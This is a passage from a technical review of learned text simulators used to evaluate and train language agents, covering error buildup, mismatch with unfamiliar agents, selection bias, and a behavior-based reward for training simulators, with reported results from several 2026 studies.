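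Other people's decisions can also be hidden from the simulator. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and then carry them out at the same time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on records of human games to predict the next board. With every player's orders in the input, it predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time. With only one player's orders, it did so 20.8% of the time overall and 1.8% in the phases where units move and fight.

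More training data helped the model learn the rules but did little to help it predict the missing orders. With 16 times as much data, accuracy rose to 93.8% when the model had every player's orders and to 24.4% when it had only one player's. Ni and colleagues also combined the game's exact rules with orders guessed by DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, and got 24.7% of boards right. Much of the remaining error therefore comes from not knowing what the other players will do, and learning the rules better would not remove it.

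This uncertainty made plans look better than they were. Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten phases against six opponents controlled by DipNet, and counted a game as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. When the models had to guess the opponents' orders, the agent succeeded more often inside the fine-tuned models and GPT-6-Sol than in the real game engine. Orders chosen inside the models and replayed in the engine succeeded far less often than orders chosen in the engine. Part of that drop may come from the replay itself, since an order is useless if the unit it names is somewhere else on the real board. A simulated auction or marketplace would also have to guess other people's choices, which affect the agent's result.

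### How errors build up

Since a simulator builds on its own earlier predictions, its mistakes can carry over to later turns. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes as a model predicts further ahead. They chose a real observation as the target, started the prediction between 1 and 20 steps earlier, and gave the model the actions in between. They kept the target the same at every distance so that differences between targets would not affect the comparison.

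One model predicted each step from its own previous predictions, as a simulator does. Another received all the actions at once and predicted only the final observation. The ScienceWorld score measures how well the facts in the predicted and real observations match, with a maximum of 100. For Jericho, a collection of text adventures, the table shows the average error in the predicted game score, so lower is better.

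| Environment and distance | Step by step | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, 1 step | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| ScienceWorld, 5 steps | 84.7 | 91.2 |
| ScienceWorld, 10 steps | 73.7 | 79.6 |
| Jericho, 1 step | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Jericho, 10 steps | 1.87 | 2.31 |
| Jericho, 20 steps | 4.69 | 3.07 |

In ScienceWorld, accuracy falls by about 21 points between 1 and 10 steps when predicting step by step, and by about 17 when predicting all the steps at once. Much of the decline therefore comes from going many steps without a real observation, not only from reusing wrong predictions. In Jericho, the step-by-step method is more accurate up to 10 steps but clearly less accurate at 20.

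Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of a single mistake using CEO-Bench, a simulation of running a company. They altered the model's written summary of the company to include a false claim that it was losing an extra $5,000 a week. For the model that worked step by step, accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points at every distance from 1 to 10 steps, and the drop neither grew steadily nor faded with distance. A false statement about something irrelevant had almost no effect.

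Wang and colleagues reduced the average loss from this error to 1.7 points by training a model to predict all the changes in one pass. This method is hard to use when testing an agent because the model needs the whole list of actions in advance, while the agent chooses each action only after reading the previous response.

How much accuracy a model loses by reusing its own predictions also depends on how much information is hidden from it. In Diplomacy, Ni and colleagues tested predictions at the fifth step, giving the model either the true board before each step or its own predicted board. They scored how well the predicted units matched the real ones, again out of 100. When the input included all players' orders, using its own boards lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 97.9 to 94.1. When the input included only one player's orders, the score fell from 86.5 to 55.4.

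According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several methods reduce this build-up of errors but none eliminates it. *Agentic World Modeling* recommends splitting long tasks into short segments and checking them often against real feedback, rather than focusing on making single steps more accurate. A WebShop experiment by Li and colleagues supports this advice. When they started GPT-4o's simulated runs with real search results, its consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so incorrect product lists were probably the main cause of that agent's lost successes. The experiment covers only one agent, though, and repeating it requires access to the real store's search engine.

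## Agents unlike those the simulator learned from

Developers usually test an agent because it is new, so the simulator's training logs seldom contain its behavior. Any difference between its score and the old agent's has to come from turns where the two choose different actions, and the logs have the fewest examples of those turns.

### Why a low error rate on the logs can mislead

Let $\varepsilon(h,a)$ be the chance that the simulator gives a seriously wrong response to action $a$ after history $h$. The average error then depends on who is acting:

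$$E_\beta = \sum_{h,a} d_\beta(h,a)\,\varepsilon(h,a), \qquad E_\pi = \sum_{h,a} d_\pi(h,a)\,\varepsilon(h,a)$$

Here β is the behavior policy (the agent that produced the logs), π is the evaluation policy (the agent under test), and *d* is the share of each agent's turns on which it takes that action after that history. Fine-tuning lowers $E_\beta$, and tests on held-out logs measure it, but the new agent's score depends on $E_\pi$. The same mismatch affects methods that estimate a score from logs alone.

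Suppose that one in a thousand logged turns in a store sorts the results by price, and that the simulator gets half of those turns wrong. These errors add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate on held-out logs. But an agent that sorts on one turn in five gets a wrong response on 10% of its turns. If the errors are independent, about 79% of its 15-turn rollouts contain at least one wrong response.

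Li and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why their simulators, which learned from GPT-4o's play, often worked badly for weaker agents. Such agents take actions that do not serve the task, which lead them to situations that GPT-4o seldom reached. GPT-4o-mini does have the lowest consistency ratio of the seven agents in ScienceWorld, TextWorld and WebShop, though not in ALFWorld. But the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o itself has the second-lowest ratio in the Qwen simulator of WebShop (0.56), well below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.82).

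Logs also leave out the actions that could have been taken instead of the recorded ones. In Diplomacy, Ni and colleagues found that language models misjudge the effects of orders that a player never gave. They also had an agent sample several sets of orders, predict the board after each, and play the best set. This helped mainly when the model knew the other players' orders.

### More logs or more varied logs

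Li and colleagues' scaling experiments measure only single-step accuracy, so they do not show whether more data or a larger model makes the scores of unfamiliar agents more accurate. Their published full results for three ScienceWorld simulators allow a rough check of the effect of data volume. One simulator learned from 4,000 GPT-4o runs, another from 40,000 GPT-4o runs, and the third from 1,000 runs each by GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

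The table covers the same seven agents as before, whose average real success rate is 45.4%. Its figures are calculated from the published success rates, and the comparison assumes that all three simulators started from the same Qwen model.

| Training logs | Average simulated success | Mean absolute gap (points) | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 runs by GPT-4o | 33.1% | 12.3 | 0.88 |
| 40,000 runs by GPT-4o | 42.1% | 8.5 | 0.68 |
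| 4,000 runs by four agents | 46.9% | 6.1 | 0.94 |

Training on ten times as much data from one agent brought the average simulated success rate much closer to the real one, but made the ranking worse. The simulator trained on less data underrates all seven agents, which leaves their order mostly intact, while the one trained on more data overrates some and underrates others. With only seven agents, the drop in ranking agreement from 0.88 to 0.68 could be chance. The mixed logs gave the best result on all three measures, with a tenth as much data as the larger single-agent set.

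Three of the seven agents contributed to the mixed logs, so the other four are a better test of how the simulator handles agents it didn't learn from. Their success rates averaged 37.2% in the real environment. The simulated average was 25.9%, about 11 points too low, when the simulator learned from GPT-4o's 4,000 runs, and 43.5%, about 6 points too high, when it learned from the mixed logs. For GPT-4-turbo, the mixed logs increased the error from 4 points too low to 14 points too high.

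Mixing agents in the logs made the simulated scores more accurate but did not clearly make the simulated plans more workable. The average consistency ratio of the four unfamiliar agents rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but their average success on replay hardly changed (33.3% and 33.7%). Most of that rise comes from GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio went from 0.49 to 0.81 because its replay success rose from 6.2% to 10.3%, a gain of about eight tasks in a test set of 200. Claude's replay success fell from 57.4% to 49.7%, even though the simulator had now learned from Claude's runs.

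*MLE-World* (2026) applies the same idea to a simulator that predicts the output of machine-learning programs without running them. Its logs come from five agent models with 4 to 122 billion parameters. They include failed runs because a search for better programs depends on accurate predictions for buggy ones.

### New rooms and real observations

A change of environment can cause less trouble than a change of agent. Li and colleagues tested their ALFWorld simulators in rooms with new layouts and in types of room that were absent from the logs. These are the results for the Qwen simulator, with the last two columns recalculated as before:

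| ALFWorld test | Average real success | Average simulated success | Mean absolute gap (points) | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 61.5% | 58.2% | 4.1 | 0.96 |
| Known room types, new layouts | 53.6% | 48.7% | 6.4 | 0.96 |
| New room types or layouts | 56.6% | 54.0% | 3.7 | 0.83 |

The lower correlation in the last row means little, since the three best agents there are within about two points of each other in the real environment. Li and colleagues conclude that the simulator learned rules that transfer rather than memorising rooms. However, the test is easier than it sounds because the simulator is given a hidden list of what the cabinets and drawers contain, so it only has to apply familiar rules to a new list, not predict the contents. A simulator of a store with new products would have no such list.

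Real observations can fill that gap, as real search results did in the WebShop experiment with GPT-4o. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li and colleagues, describes "hallucination drift", in which the simulator's responses, without such observations, move away from those of any real environment as the agent explores states the simulator never learned about. One remedy it describes is to keep the state in a database. In AWM, a collection of synthetic tool environments, each tool call becomes a query to a real SQLite database.

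Anchoring only part of the loop to the real environment may not help. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* tested this by training an agent in simulated WebShop. The researchers also ran each action in the real store and had the simulator predict the next page from the real history, but the agent still read simulated pages. This agent reached 45.0% success in the real store, compared with 56.5% for one trained for the same number of updates in the ordinary simulator, possibly because the agent and the simulator were working from different histories.

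### Choosing the best of many agents

Selection creates a problem even if every candidate is equally good. Suppose that each of *K* agents would really complete 40% of tasks, and that a developer tests them all on *N* simulated tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score varies by chance, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6/*N*. The simulator may also favour some agents over others, which adds an error with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected score of the winner is

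$$0.40 + m_K\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{N} + \sigma_{\text{sim}}^2}$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws: 1.16 for 5 agents, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. For $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$ the table uses 6 points, which is about the spread of the seven agents' errors in the WebShop results of Li and colleagues. Part of that spread is sampling noise, so 6 points is probably somewhat high.

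| Agents compared | 100 tasks, unbiased simulator | 100 tasks, simulator error of 6 points | 1,000 tasks, simulator error of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.7% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 49.1% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 52.3% | 59.4% | 55.5% |

In the simulator, the highest-scoring of the 20 agents appears to complete over half of the tasks, but it really completes 40%. Running ten times as many simulated tasks removes only a small part of this overestimate, because the simulator repeats its error on every new batch. Retesting that agent on new simulated tasks also leaves most of the overestimate, so the developer needs real runs to find the rest. The overestimate is smaller if the simulator's errors are similar for all the agents.

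When the agents do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the scores have the errors in the middle column (about 7.7 points), the expected real lead is 25/(25 + 60), or 29%, of the simulated lead. An agent that scores 15 points above the average would have an expected real lead of about 4 points.

The same thing can happen within a single task. Li and colleagues let agents in the real WebShop check a purchase in the simulator first and buy only if it predicted success. The success rate of the seven agents rose by an average of 4.6 points with at most two checks per task, but by only 3.4 points with up to fifty. GPT-4-turbo went from 17.7% without checks to 33.3% with up to two and 25.6% with up to fifty. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and therefore its behavior. Selection could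 also contribute, since the simulator is more likely to predict success for a wrong product at least once when there are more checks. GPT-4o kept improving up to fifty checks, so neither effect holds for every agent.

### Training an agent against the simulator

Reinforcement learning searches over far more policies than a developer choosing from a list of candidates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. On a large enough set of policies, such as all those whose behavior may depend on the time step, every simulator is exploitable unless it orders all the policies as the real environment does or rates them all the same.

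If real and simulated success do not rise in the same direction everywhere, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. A simulator can therefore rank seven agents perfectly and still give higher scores to changes that make an agent worse. The theorem does not establish how large these reversals are or whether training would lead to them.

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* compares two Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents on 200 tasks in the real WebShop store. One agent was trained in the real store and the other in the public simulator from *From Word to World*.

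| Success in the real store after | 30 updates | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the real store | 37.0% | 52.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| Training in the simulator | 29.5% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Training in the simulator worked, though less well, but its success labels became less accurate as training continued. The researchers replayed 1,024 simulated rollouts from each of several checkpoints. After 30 updates, 37 rollouts succeeded in the simulator but failed on replay. After 75 updates, 131 did, while the opposite error stayed between 8 and 12. The simulated success rate was therefore 2 to 3 points above the replay success rate at first and about 12 points above it later, so the simulated score alone would have overstated progress between those checkpoints by about nine points.

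Using real rewards helped even when the pages were still simulated. After 30 more updates from the same checkpoint, the agent succeeded on 60.0% of tasks in the real store when trained with real rewards and 51.0% when trained with simulated ones. The best schedule trained the agent in the real store for 30 updates, then in the real store for a random half of the tasks and in the simulator for the rest. This agent reached 68.5%, compared with 63.5% for one trained only in the real store, but a 5-point difference on 200 tasks could be due to chance.

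A simulator trained on logs without failures can greatly underestimate how often a new policy fails. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes rebuilt simulators of a walking robot that were accurate on held-out recordings. None of the 10,000 rows of training data recorded a fall. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics program. In the learned simulators, their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy. Another rebuilt simulator, with five prediction heads, erred in the opposite direction, predicting a fall in every episode by about step 17.

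One response is to search for the policies on which the simulator errs most and collect new data from them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) does this through a game between the simulator and an adversary that looks for those policies. In continuous control tasks, this method reduced prediction error in the regions that matter for control by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

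### Predicted outcomes in place of experiments

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to write machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions. Running each program takes up to 20 minutes and requires its own sandbox and graphics processor. The paper's method, WMRL, instead uses a language model to read the program and predict its outcome. This model has the same base model as the agent and was not trained as a simulator.

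They write the predicted score of a program τ as

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

where *r* is the true score, *b* is a systematic bias and ξ is random noise with mean zero. The two errors have different effects on training. Noise makes each update less reliable, which smaller steps can offset. The bound they derive for bias does not shrink with more training or smaller steps.

Bias in the simulator's scores can mislead training even when it preserves the order of attempts. In GRPO, the training algorithm, the agent attempts a task several times, and attempts that score above the group's average are reinforced. Suppose the true scores of three attempts are 0, 0.2 and 1, so the middle one is below the average of 0.4. If the simulator scores them 0, 0.8 and 1, the middle one is above the average of 0.6, and training reinforces it.

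The remedy is to run about 10% of the groups for real and use the results in two ways:

1. **Removing bias.** Yang and colleagues fit a curve from predicted to true scores, with the one restriction that it never decreases, and apply it to all the other predictions. They refit it as training goes on, because the bias changes with the agent.
2. **Reducing the effect of noise.** Groups with real results get more weight in each update, up to four times as much, when the corrected predictions disagree more with the real scores.

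The table gives the average leaderboard percentile on 14 competitions held out from training.

| Source of rewards | 4B agent | GPU-hours | 9B agent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | – | 9.6 | – |
| Real execution | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Predictions with both corrections | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

Uncorrected predictions gave about 70% of the improvement that real execution gave, with less than a third of the computation. Adding the real results without the curve or the weighting helped little (13.5 and 16.8), so most of the further gain came from those two corrections. The curve alone gave 15.7 and 19.4, and the weighting alone gave 14.9 and 18.0. With only 14 competitions, the method's lead over real execution may be due to chance, but the reduction in computation is large.

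A curve that never decreases can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it cannot correct the order of two agents if the simulator has reversed them. The need to refit the curve suggests that a correction based on old agents may not suit a new one.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a different use of real runs, in which the system executes a few of the proposals its predictor rates highest and adds the outcomes to the records the predictor uses. This targets selection bias, because the top-rated proposals are the most likely to be overrated.

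### Transfer to real benchmarks

The Qwen Team also trained agents in its simulator and tested them on benchmarks outside it. The results below, from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, are for agents with 35 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| MCPMark (tool use) | 21.5 | 33.8 |
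| WideSearch (web research, score per item) | 34.0 | 50.3 |

The quality of the simulator mattered. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model with a lower score on AgentWorldBench, simulated the first two kinds of task, the agent gained 1.3 points on one and lost 0.1 on the other. For tool use, the large gain again depended on detailed instructions, which also had the simulator add obstacles such as intermittent errors and incomplete results. Without these instructions, the MCPMark score reached only 24.6.

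The web research agent trained in 1,000 invented worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 made-up facts, such as a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029. The simulator had instructions to keep full answers out of the search snippets, so the agent had to open pages to find them. Over the first 60 training steps, this agent reached 50.3 on WideSearch, while one trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulator-trained agent learned to open more pages per task, rising from 2.5 to 4.0. The agent trained on live search fell from 2.5 to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information.

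This simulator trained a better agent partly because it differed from a real search engine. It would have been misleading as a test environment because it made searching harder than it really is, and because there is no real success rate for finding invented facts to compare with the simulated one. Good transfer is evidence that the simulator rewards useful behavior, but it does not show that the simulator's success rates are accurate.

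Training can also hide errors that would distort an evaluation score. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. In the WebShop study, a group of eight false successes taught the agent nothing wrong, but an evaluation would count eight successes instead of none. The same study compared two graders of AWM's tool tasks, a program and a language model. They disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 verdicts, but in 139 of 144 groups each grader gave all the attempts the same mark, so neither produced a learning signal from those groups.

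Training in a simulator made the web agent of Hashmi and colleagues much better in a real browser, although its performance in the simulator was greatly inflated both before and after training. *RESET* (2026) found something similar for robots that practise in a reconstructed copy of their surroundings. When defects were introduced into the copy one at a time, the robots could still learn most skills there, but the success rates measured in it were not trustworthy. Practice suffered when a defect hid a failure that would occur in an accurate copy.

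## Training a simulator to preserve the agent's decisions

A wrong product description may not affect what an agent does, but a missing product can force it to act differently. Huang and colleagues therefore took the fine-tuned simulators that Li and colleagues published with *From Word to World* and trained them further, rewarding them for generating pages on which an agent would act as it would on the real page.

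### From matching text to matching behavior

Earlier rewards measure how closely a prediction resembles the real response. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict how an action changes a web page. The reward was an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of real changes that the model predicted. Training raised this score from 49.9% to 65.1%. A web agent that used the trained model to compare several actions before choosing one completed 14.3% of its tasks, up from 12.1% with the version before this training, so more accurate text can help an agent a little.

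An F1 score penalises a harmless rewording as much as a wrong price. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares meanings instead, by encoding the predicted and real text as vectors and basing the reward on their similarity. But two pages can have nearly the same meaning and still lead to different decisions. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li and colleagues arrange these rewards by their distance from the literal text, and place the method of Huang and colleagues further from it than both because it scores the agent's next decision rather than resemblance.

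### The reward, step by step

Huang and colleagues call a simulator functionally consistent if the agent's choices have about the same probabilities after a simulated response as after the real one. With $\pi$ for the agent, $h$ for the history, $o$ for the real response and $\hat o$ for the predicted one:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid h, \hat o) \approx \pi(\cdot \mid h, o)$$

The dot stands for every possible action. Comparing all of them is impractical, since a search box alone accepts endless queries. The agent that a developer will later want to test may also not exist yet. Huang and colleagues therefore use a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, the reference model, in place of the agent, and compare only the action that GPT-4o took next in the training logs.

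The calculation has four steps.

1. The simulator reads a logged history that ends with an action and predicts the response.
2. The reference model reads the same history with the real response. It does not choose an action. It calculates how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of the logged next action is, and the logarithms of these probabilities are averaged over the action's tokens.
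3. The reference model does the same with the predicted response.
4. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the two averages.

For an action $a$ with $|a|$ tokens, the average log-likelihood after a response $x$ and the reward are

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{k=1}^{|a|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid h, x, a_{<k}), \qquad R = -\,\big|\ell(\hat o) - \ell(o)\big|$$

For training, Huang and colleagues convert $R$ to $e^{R}$, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when the two averages match.

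In this invented example, the logged next action is a click on a particular shirt, and it is four tokens long.

| Page | Probabilities of the four tokens | Average log-likelihood | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real page | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.28 | – | – |
| Shirt listed, other details wrong | 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.34 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Shirt missing | 0.9, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | −1.93 | 1.64 | 0.19 |
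| Only the shirt listed | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.79 |

The last row shows why the difference has to be absolute. A page that lists only the right shirt makes the logged click more likely than it is on the real page. Without the absolute value, this page would get the highest score, and training would make the store too easy.

The training algorithm is GRPO, applied to several predictions for the same history. In Wu and colleagues' formula, each prediction's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The three simulated pages above have advantages of 0.93, −1.39 and 0.46, so training would make the first and third kinds of page more likely and the second less likely. The page with only one shirt has a positive advantage because the group includes a much worse page.

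### Deleting the product the agent needs

To compare this score with others, Huang and colleagues altered 100 real responses in several ways and scored each altered version against the original. The table also shows whether an agent chose the same action when given each version.

| Alteration | Behavioral score | Same action chosen | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 0.740 | 1.000 |
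| Content shuffled | 0.671 | 0.660 | 1.000 |
| Irrelevant content added | 0.845 | 0.740 | 0.891 |
| Irrelevant products deleted | 0.763 | 0.600 | 0.803 |
| Target product deleted | 0.100 | 0.370 | 0.961 |

Deleting the target removes little text, so word overlap stays at 0.961, compared with 0.803 for deleting products the agent doesn't need. The behavioral score ranks the two deletions in the opposite order. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, also wrongly scores deleting the target higher, at 0.974 versus 0.859. Huang and colleagues report that a GPT-4o judge also fails if it compares the two pages without knowing the next action.

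This is good evidence against using text similarity as a reward, but weaker evidence for the behavioral score. The behavioral score depends on the probability of the logged next action. Deleting the target makes that action impossible, so a low score was almost guaranteed.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version closer to their definition, which averages the gaps over the logged action and several alternatives. It gave 0.210 when irrelevant products were missing and 0.291 when the target was missing, but they wanted the missing target to give the lower score. They explain that the alternatives dilute the effect of losing the logged action. The alternatives may also have included clicks on the deleted products. If so, the score should have fallen, because an agent can no longer choose those products by mistake.

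### Training on logged steps

The training data come from the GPT-4o logs that Li and colleagues used, split into single steps. Each sample contains a history, the real response and the next logged action, so this stage needs no new runs in the real environment. Huang and colleagues kept 4,321 steps from WebShop and 6,000 from TextWorld, favoring difficult ones. In WebShop, they counted a step as difficult if the original simulator's predicted page had a word overlap below 0.35 with the real page. This filter conflicts with their own test, because a predicted page that lacks only the target product would have an overlap near 0.96 and never enter the training set.

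They trained four simulators, one based on Qwen2.5-7B and one on Llama-3.1-8B for each of the two environments. A typical run took about two days on eight A100 graphics processors. For each history, the simulator wrote five predictions at an unusually high sampling temperature of 1.3. At 1.0, the five were nearly identical because the earlier fine-tuning had reduced the variation in the simulator's output. Identical predictions receive identical rewards, so the simulator can't learn from them.

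Every training sample starts from a correct history, so the simulator does not learn to recover from its own earlier mistakes. It also gets little training on how an episode should end, because the last response has no next action from which to compute the reward. The reward can still discourage ending an episode too early, since a false victory message makes the logged next action unlikely.

### More consistent replays and fewer false successes

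Huang and colleagues tested the simulators with four agents on 200 tasks in each environment. Their main measure is the pairwise consistency ratio, the share of tasks an agent completes in the real environment that also succeed when its simulated actions are replayed. The table gives the ratio before and after the further training.

| Agent | TextWorld, Qwen | TextWorld, Llama | WebShop, Qwen | WebShop, Llama |
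|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.678 → 0.730 | 0.563 → 0.621 | 0.345 → 0.483 | 0.345 → 0.345 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.500 → 0.536 | 0.634 → 0.706 | 0.455 → 0.485 | 0.485 → 0.515 |
| GPT-4o | 0.990 → 0.990 | 0.945 → 0.990 | 0.760 → 0.840 | 0.710 → 0.890 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.935 → 0.990 | 0.730 → 0.740 | 0.690 → 0.720 |

The ratio rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons and stayed the same in three, with an average gain of 0.051. Many of the gains are small in absolute terms. In the Qwen simulator of WebShop, the gains are about four more tasks for Qwen3-8B, three for GPT-4o and one each for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.

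A sign test on 13 gains and no losses gives a p-value of 0.0002, but the test requires independent comparisons. These comparisons share tasks and agents, and they come from only four simulators, each of which Huang and colleagues trained once. If each simulator counts as one comparison, four improvements out of four give a p-value of 0.125. The consistent direction is encouraging, but establishing how large the effect usually is would take repeated training runs.

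The clearest improvement is for very weak agents in TextWorld, whose success the original simulator greatly exaggerated.

| TextWorld, 200 games | Real successes | False positives before | False positives after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 85 (42.5%) | 19 (9.5%) | 57.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 | 69 (34.5%) | 34 (17.0%) | 65.0% | 82.0% |

Run lengths suggest that training made the simulator less likely to declare victory too early. The share of Qwen3-0.6B's simulated games that reach the step limit rose from 57.5% to 90.5%, much closer to the 100% in the real program. But the scores are still far from accurate. Only 5 of Qwen3-1.7B's 39 successes in the improved simulator are on games that it completes in the real program. For GPT-5, which completes every real game, training had almost no room to help, and the simulator marked one success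 as a failure.

In WebShop, false positives fell from 17 to 12 for Qwen3-8B and from 21 to 15 for Qwen3-32B. Part of the drop for Qwen3-32B came from the simulator predicting fewer successes overall, since true positives also fell, from 17 to 16.

Across the four agents in the main comparison, the mean absolute gap between simulated and real success rates shrank after training in three of the simulators but grew from 1.1 to 2.5 points in the Qwen simulator of WebShop. That increase came mostly from GPT-5, whose simulated rate rose from 39% to about 43% while its real rate was 39%. The recalculated leaderboard correlations also showed mixed effects on rankings.

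Some WebShop runs still time out in the improved simulator, and these account for most of the remaining loss for Qwen3-32B. The agent's 16 real successes that were also scored as successes in the improved simulator succeeded on replay. The published rates imply that its other 17 real successes all timed out in the simulator and failed on replay. Huang and colleagues chose not to add a reward for ending episodes because they thought it would favour short episodes over accurate ones.

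The step-by-step results also fall well short of functional consistency. Huang and colleagues aligned each agent's simulated and real runs and counted how often the agent took the same action in both. In the Qwen simulator of WebShop, the share rose from 27.3% to 33.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 68.6% to 71.1% for GPT-4o. One different action can make later actions differ too, so these figures exaggerate the simulator's errors. Comparing two real runs would have provided a fairer baseline.

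Agents in the real WebShop succeeded more often when they used a simulator to compare five possible actions at each step, but the improved simulator added little to the gain from the original. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 14.5% without a simulator to 24.0% with the original and 25.5% with the improved one. For GPT-4o, the rates were 19.0%, 26.0% and 26.5%.

### Is the behavioral reward responsible?

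Further training might change a simulator whatever the reward, so Huang and colleagues repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but with text-based rewards. One used word overlap, adapted from the F1 reward of Wu and colleagues, and the other used exact match. On average over the 16 comparisons, the pairwise ratio rose by 0.051 with the behavioral reward and by 0.007 with exact match, and fell by 0.004 with word overlap. Word overlap lowered the ratio especially for weaker agents in WebShop, where Qwen3-32B's ratio in the Llama simulator fell from 0.485 to 0.364.

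These controls make it unlikely that extra training alone explains the gains, but the behavioral reward's advantage over word overlap depends on the measure. For GPT-5 in the Qwen simulator of WebShop, 41.5% of replays succeeded after training on word overlap and 37.5% after training with the behavioral reward. The pairwise ratio was the same for both, so the extra successes with word overlap were on tasks that GPT-5 had failed in its real run. In the Llama simulators, Qwen3-8B's step-by-step agreement improved almost as much with word overlap as with the behavioral reward. In TextWorld, it rose from 33.3% to 45.1% with word overlap and to 45.3% with the behavioral reward.

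An uninformative reward would have been another useful control. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) used one in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* to study agents that learn to predict the next observation before they are tested on tasks. Their results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, with a list of valid actions in the prompt.

| Reward during training | Task success per attempt | Correct predictions |
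|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 45.8% |
| Similarity to the true next observation | 37.3% | 57.0% |
| Similarity to an observation from another step | 34.6% | 27.3% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 52.8% |

Most of the improvement in task success did not depend on correct information about the environment. Training with the coin-flip reward also made the model's predictions more accurate, except in ScienceWorld, where they became slightly less accurate. These models had no earlier training as simulators, so they may have had more to gain from practice of any kind than Huang and colleagues' simulators. These results are a reason to include a random reward in future tests of simulator training, particularly when the gain is only a few tasks.

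### One action and one reference model

The reward checks the probability of only one action, so a simulated page can match the real page on that probability and still lead to different behavior. Suppose the logged click has a 60% chance on both pages. On the real page, the remaining 40% goes to a similar shirt in the wrong size. The simulated page omits that shirt, and the 40% goes to a new search. The simulated page gets a perfect score, even though an agent that would have bought the wrong shirt now searches again. Products that are irrelevant to GPT-4o may be the ones a weaker agent buys.

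Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that the decision at each step often depends on whether the agent still picks the correct action. This is plausible in TextWorld, where GPT-4o wins almost every game. But in WebShop, GPT-4o fails most tasks, and the logs of Li and colleagues include its failures, so many of the logged actions were probably poor choices. Preserving a poor choice still helps predict the agent's behavior, but it doesn't preserve the distinction between right and wrong actions.

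The reward also depends only on the agent's next action. If a page gives the wrong exit from a room and the agent doesn't need that exit until ten turns later, the error may not change the probability of the next action. The original simulator spoiled the lettuce game by breaking the connection between two rooms. After the simulator's further training, Qwen3-8B won that game in nine steps. It first tried to "rest" the lettuce on the stove, and the simulator rejected the verb, as the real game would. But the agent never left the kitchen, so the win is not evidence that the simulator had learned the map.

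The choice of reference model affects the results. Huang and colleagues retrained the Qwen simulator of WebShop with two other reference models and remeasured the pairwise consistency ratio.

| Agent tested | Original simulator | Reference: Qwen3-8B | Reference: Ministral-3-8B | Reference: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.483 | 0.345 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.485 | 0.576 | 0.455 |
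| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.782 | 0.730 |

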